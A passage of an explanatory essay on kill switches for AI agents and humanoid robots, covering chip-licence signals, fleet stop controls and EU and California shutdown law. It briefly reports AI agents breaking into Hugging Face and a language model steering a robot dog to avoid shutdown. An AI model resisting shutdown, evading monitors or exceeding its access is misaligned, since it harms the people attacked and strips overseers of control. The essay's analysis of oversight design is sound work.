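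How quickly an authority can stop a chip depends on how long the chip's licence lasts. With a 30-day licence, an authority that decides to stop a chip on a random day has to wait 15 days on average. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days, so any given licence would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of running out during it. Hall reports a much faster version in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests there that every chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities each minute to keep working.

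A one-minute signal would cut the average wait to about 30 seconds, but it would have to be very reliable. Even if 99.99 percent of the messages got through, each chip would miss about 53 of the 525,600 sent each year, and each miss would stop it. Letting chips tolerate ten missed messages would prevent most of these accidental stops but delay a deliberate one by ten minutes. That delay seems acceptable for software. The signal would not replace a robot's emergency stop, but it could keep a planner from continuing to send out robots.

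Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism in all the most advanced ones. Even then, it would not cover chips that people already own, or a model small enough to run on a robot's own computer. If a dangerous agent ran on the same chips as a hospital's records system, withdrawing the chips' licence would stop both.

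A chip licence gives the decision to somebody at a distance, who has to be reachable and trustworthy, while Musk's control ROM rests on the opposite idea. The two could work together if the licence controlled the data centre and the ROM controlled the robot's body, as long as an expired licence made the robots stop gently.

### Whether "kill switch" is the wrong idea

The incident turned these technical questions into a public argument. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. In September, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the possibility of mandatory kill switches, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, which Musk backed. President Trump opposed a kill-switch requirement as unnecessary regulation,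 though he also said that people would always have something, "a little gear," to stop a robot they didn't like.

Several experts think the phrase is misleading. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to talk about one switch because AI depends on so many connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to talk about an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says these are hopeless unless a company has decided beforehand how it will respond. In *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, an essay first published by The Conversation, Wintermeier (2026) adds that the metaphor hides the human decisions involved.

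The events at OpenAI support the point about human decisions. Staff had an alert and could have stopped the test on 27 June, but they advised against stopping it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that companies have enough incentive to use a switch even when it is trivial to build, because stopping a system costs them money and sets them back against competitors. OpenAI has since put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, at what it calls significant cost, so companies will sometimes accept the expense, though in this case OpenAI did so after the damage had occurred.

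The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and treats a compulsory switch as a danger in itself. A switch that could halt every system at once would be an attractive target for an enemy or a blackmailer. That is a good reason to limit what one command can do and to ensure that hospitals, power grids and robots can cope when a remote system stops. It is a weaker argument against local switches, which affect only one machine or account.

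Vermeer considers a worldwide shutdown "almost impossible", but thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far, and says a local switch may amount to unplugging a cable. DW, the German broadcaster, describes kill switches of different types and levels. The software company MuleSoft already sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and that blocks the login details the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the switch presumably can't withdraw access that the agent has obtained somewhere else.

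Partial stops limited the damage in July, even though nobody had planned them as a response to this attack. Hugging Face closed the routes into its systems, replaced the stolen login details and rebuilt the affected machines, without knowing where the agents were running. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions during the attack failed. Many runs had ended by 12 July, which removed the coordinators. A fixed time limit on every run would do this reliably and, unlike a kill switch, would work even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

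So the critics are right that no single switch would have ended the incident, but that is a reason to have more switches and to decide beforehand who uses them. A robot whose planner runs elsewhere needs at least a button that stops the body, a command that keeps the planner from sending a replacement, and a time limit on any unsupervised task. The person standing next to the robot fully controls only the button. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert even the researchers running the test, and a robot's owner would know far less than they did about what was happening in the data centre.

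## Who holds the switch: owners, manufacturers and the law

Musk's local stop, which the person beside a robot controls, protects owners from the maker and from intruders, but on its own it gives nobody a way to halt a whole fleet at once after a bad update. If the maker can stop every robot from its servers, it can halt the fleet, but so can anyone who breaks into those servers, and the maker can refuse to act when people need it to.

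### The 2023 pledge and the "robot army"

In 2023 Musk promised that Tesla would not override a user who had switched Optimus off. On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, he was asked what stood in the way of bringing Optimus to market. He described how hard the hands were to build, then turned to his own voting power at Tesla. The Autopian's *Tesla's Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What's Most Important* quotes him asking whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". He wanted "a strong influence" over the army, though not control, and said he would not feel comfortable building it otherwise.

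Musk was arguing for a pay package that would raise his stake in Tesla from 13 percent to about a quarter if the company met targets that included delivering a million Optimus robots. He wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Finviz's *2 Big Highlights From Tesla's Q3 Earnings Call*. Shareholders approved the package that November.

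The two statements are compatible because the pledge was about a command to a single robot, and the remarks to investors were about who runs the company. But whoever runs Tesla decides what software the robots receive, what they do when nobody has stopped them, and whether the next model has a local stop. The pledge was also a post on X, not a term in a sales contract. Shareholders who can dismiss the chief executive have a check on these decisions, but using it could take weeks, while a software update can reach a fleet within hours.

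A second company, xAI, may be involved. On the same call, Musk said Optimus uses xAI's Grok model to recognise and generate speech, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. He said the full Grok was far too large to fit in a car. A smaller version could run inside the robot, but if Optimus sends speech to a data centre, a spoken "stop" would work only while xAI's service was available.

### When the person in charge orders the harm

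A stop button is useful only if somebody who can press it wants the robot to stop. Suppose a man orders his robot to hold a visitor down. He would have no reason to press the button. Tesla could stop the robot remotely, but only if it knew about the attack. Doing so would not break the 2023 pledge, which only keeps the company from cancelling a user's stop.

The visitor has a better chance if anyone is allowed to stop the robot, as with the spoken command Musk described in 2022. But the owner could have disconnected the microphone, and a button on the back of the robot's neck is hard to reach when the robot is holding your arms. If the visitor stops the robot, the owner can start it again.

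The imbalance is worse with many robots. A government or company that commands ten thousand of them controls ten thousand stop buttons, while each person facing them can reach one at most. Human soldiers and guards sometimes refuse an unlawful order, which limits what their commander can do. Robots that obey every order remove that limit, and making them accept shutdown more readily does not restore it, because the commander also decides when to shut them down. To protect people, the robots must refuse some orders, or courts, police or shareholders must be able to stop the commander.

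### The stolen farm machines

Some machines can already be disabled remotely. In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. They could not use it because someone had locked it remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. DW reported that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters that cost $300,000 each.

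It is not clear who sent the command that disabled the stolen John Deere tractors. CNN's account relied on a Ukrainian businessman. Farm Equipment (2022) credited the dealer, Agrotek. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) noted that the reports did not identify the sender, and that Deere can control some of the machines' functions wirelessly.

A stop button on the machines would have been useless here, because the thieves had them. The remote lock protected the rightful owner across a war zone. The same connection could let a maker lock out a farmer over a disputed bill, or let an intruder stop the harvest in a whole region. If outsiders can't tell whether the dealer or the maker used the lock, they will also find it hard to hold anyone responsible for misusing it. A humanoid would also have to get down safely before it locked, whereas a combine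 can stay standing in the field.

### Splitting the power to stop a fleet

The broadcast command suggested earlier, which can stop a fleet but never restart it, still depends on whoever holds it. A thief could misuse it, and its rightful holder could refuse to use it.

Several organisations could share control of the stop button. For example, the maker, a safety regulator and an independent testing body could each hold a digital key, and any two keys could stop the fleet. To use invented figures, if each key had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, a thief would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of getting two. If each organisation were ready to act within ten minutes in nine emergencies out of ten, at least two would be ready in about 97 percent of emergencies, compared with 90 percent for a single key holder.

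So sharing the command can make it harder to steal and easier to use. But the figures apply only if the three organisations succeed and fail independently. A government that pressured all three at once, or a flaw in software they all used, could defeat the arrangement.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, has the most detailed rules on stopping robots. The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, and California came close to requiring an off switch for the largest AI models.

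| Law | Who must be able to stop what | Resistance by the machine | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Machinery Regulation** (applies from 20 January 2027) | Whoever reaches the emergency stop: the machine, and sometimes others working with it | Nothing may block a stop once someone has ordered it | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some safety functions that use machine learning |
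| **EU AI Act, Article 14** (December 2027 or August 2028) | The people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system: that system | No specific rule | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
| **California's SB 1047** (vetoed in 2024) | The developer: its largest models and the copies it controls | No specific rule, though some unrequested behaviour had to be reported | A yearly outside auditor and the state's Attorney General |

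Tesla hopes to start delivering Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027, so robots it sells to European factories would come under the new Machinery Regulation. The emergency stop must be "clearly visible and quickly accessible". A button on the back of the neck may not qualify, since a person facing the robot can't see it. The stop must also work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which is difficult for a machine that may fall over. But where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible, so a humanoid that sometimes falls when someone stops it could still be legal.

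The rules against tampering are broader than Musk's promise because they cover interference by any route, including a cable or a Bluetooth device, and require the control system to withstand malicious attacks that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. But they are weaker in that they don't forbid the manufacturer to change the stop software. The machine must record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and the manufacturer must be able to show the authorities which versions of the safety software it has installed over the past five years. These records would not prevent Tesla from weakening the stop, but they would make the change much harder to hide.

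The regulation might conflict with a stop that "cannot be changed", because it requires that machines whose behaviour evolves can be corrected "at all times" to keep them safe. A maker could probably comply by letting a technician replace the chip.

Two provisions come close to covering shutdown resistance. A machine "shall not be prevented from stopping" after someone has given the command, and it must not change its own safety settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning. In Palisade's experiment, the language model controlling a robot dog acted to avoid shutdown after someone had pressed the red button. If the robot had been on sale, it would probably have broken the first rule. No provision specifically covers a robot that keeps people from reaching the button.

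The regulation requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This could cover a factory system that sends a second robot to fetch a crate after a worker has stopped the first. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard, so a robot with a remote planner must stay safe when the connection drops. For a fleet spread across different buildings, the regulation relies on authorities to withdraw or recall the product and does not require a remote stop.

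The EU's Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines designed for the military or the police, whose operators are the most likely to order a robot to use force. It also excludes some household appliances covered by other EU product laws, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes a humanoid that cooks and cleans. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but they need an outside body if a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve. This might apply to a program that learns how to lower a robot safely.

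**The AI Act.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Requiring a safe state suits a humanoid better than requiring the fastest possible stop, because a robot holding a patient may need to finish putting the patient down. But the article gives the right to press the button only to people whom the organisation using the system has assigned to oversee it, not to visitors, patients or people who use a robot privately at home.

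In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the date Article 14 takes effect to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also took machinery out of the article's direct scope to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

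For about 18 months, a robot sold in Europe will need an emergency stop, but the AI Act's oversight rules will not yet apply to it in either form. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect of the new requirements will depend on how the Commission words them. If the Commission keeps the phrase "in a safe state", manufacturers may have to prove that a humanoid can stop without falling on anyone.

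Even a well-worded rule depends on the person at the button. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea", although people often can't tell how an AI system reached its result. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

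California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training. This meant being able to stop the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers also had to write down in advance when they would use this power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off customers who were training such a model.

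Dangerous incidents had to be reported to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including some in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. But the shutdown duty did not extend to copies on other people's computers, so it would not have covered a model that had escaped.

OpenAI could already stop its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so the duty to have an off switch would have made little difference. The duty to decide beforehand when to use the switch might have helped more, because OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

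The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that society had too often waited for technology to cause harm before acting. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Musk said California should probably pass it. Opponents included OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation.

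Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict rules. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

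Newsom's point about small models is a good one for robots. On the October 2025 call, Musk estimated that Tesla's own models were less than a tenth the size of Grok, so the software that moves Optimus's arms might well have fallen below the bill's threshold. That is a reason to add a rule about robots, but it does little to show that developers of the largest models should be free to train them without an off switch. Newsom himself agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

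**Laws since the veto.** California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. It does address a model's resistance to control more directly than SB 1047 did. Large developers must tell the state's emergency services office when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The office can't shut the model down itself.

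South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of high-impact AI in more general terms. In China, Shanghai industry groups issued voluntary guidelines for humanoid robots in 2024 that call for emergency response systems. A federal off-switch requirement in the United States looks unlikely while President Trump opposes the idea.

### The cost of pressing the button

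All these rules concern whether someone can stop a machine, but their willingness to do it also depends on what they would lose. Musk told investors in October 2025 that an Optimus robot could probably do five times as much work in a year as a person, because it could run day and night, and that working would become optional. If he is right, stopping the robots will become much more expensive, especially once the people who used to do the work have left or forgotten how.

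Suppose a robot replaces five workers who each cost $60,000 a year, so its work is worth about $820 a day. The bad update imagined earlier injured 1,600 people a day across a million robots. If each injury is valued at $100,000, the harm comes to $160 per robot per day. While former workers can still fill in, a stop costs $80 per robot per day, and a manager who thinks only about money would stop the fleet if the fault seemed at least 50 percent likely. Once nobody can fill in, a stop costs the full $820, and the same manager would keep the robots running even if the fault were certain.

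These prices are invented, and most people would not weigh injuries only in dollars. But stopping robots can also injure people. If a care home has one nurse at night and robots do all the lifting, pressing the button may leave residents on the floor. Emergency stops on factory machines work partly because people can press them without thinking about the consequences, which a nurse can't do when residents depend on the robots.

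SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible, since cutting off a model that helps run a power grid could do more harm than leaving it on. But the requirement would also have given developers an excuse to delay a shutdown, especially those whose models were most widely used.

A hospital could avoid some of this dependence by buying robots from two makers, so that a fault in one fleet leaves the other working. It could also switch off all its robots for one eight-hour shift a month and have people do the work. That would take about 1 percent of the robots' time, keep the staff in practice and show which jobs can't wait. A hospital that couldn't get through the shift would need to hire more people before it bought more robots.
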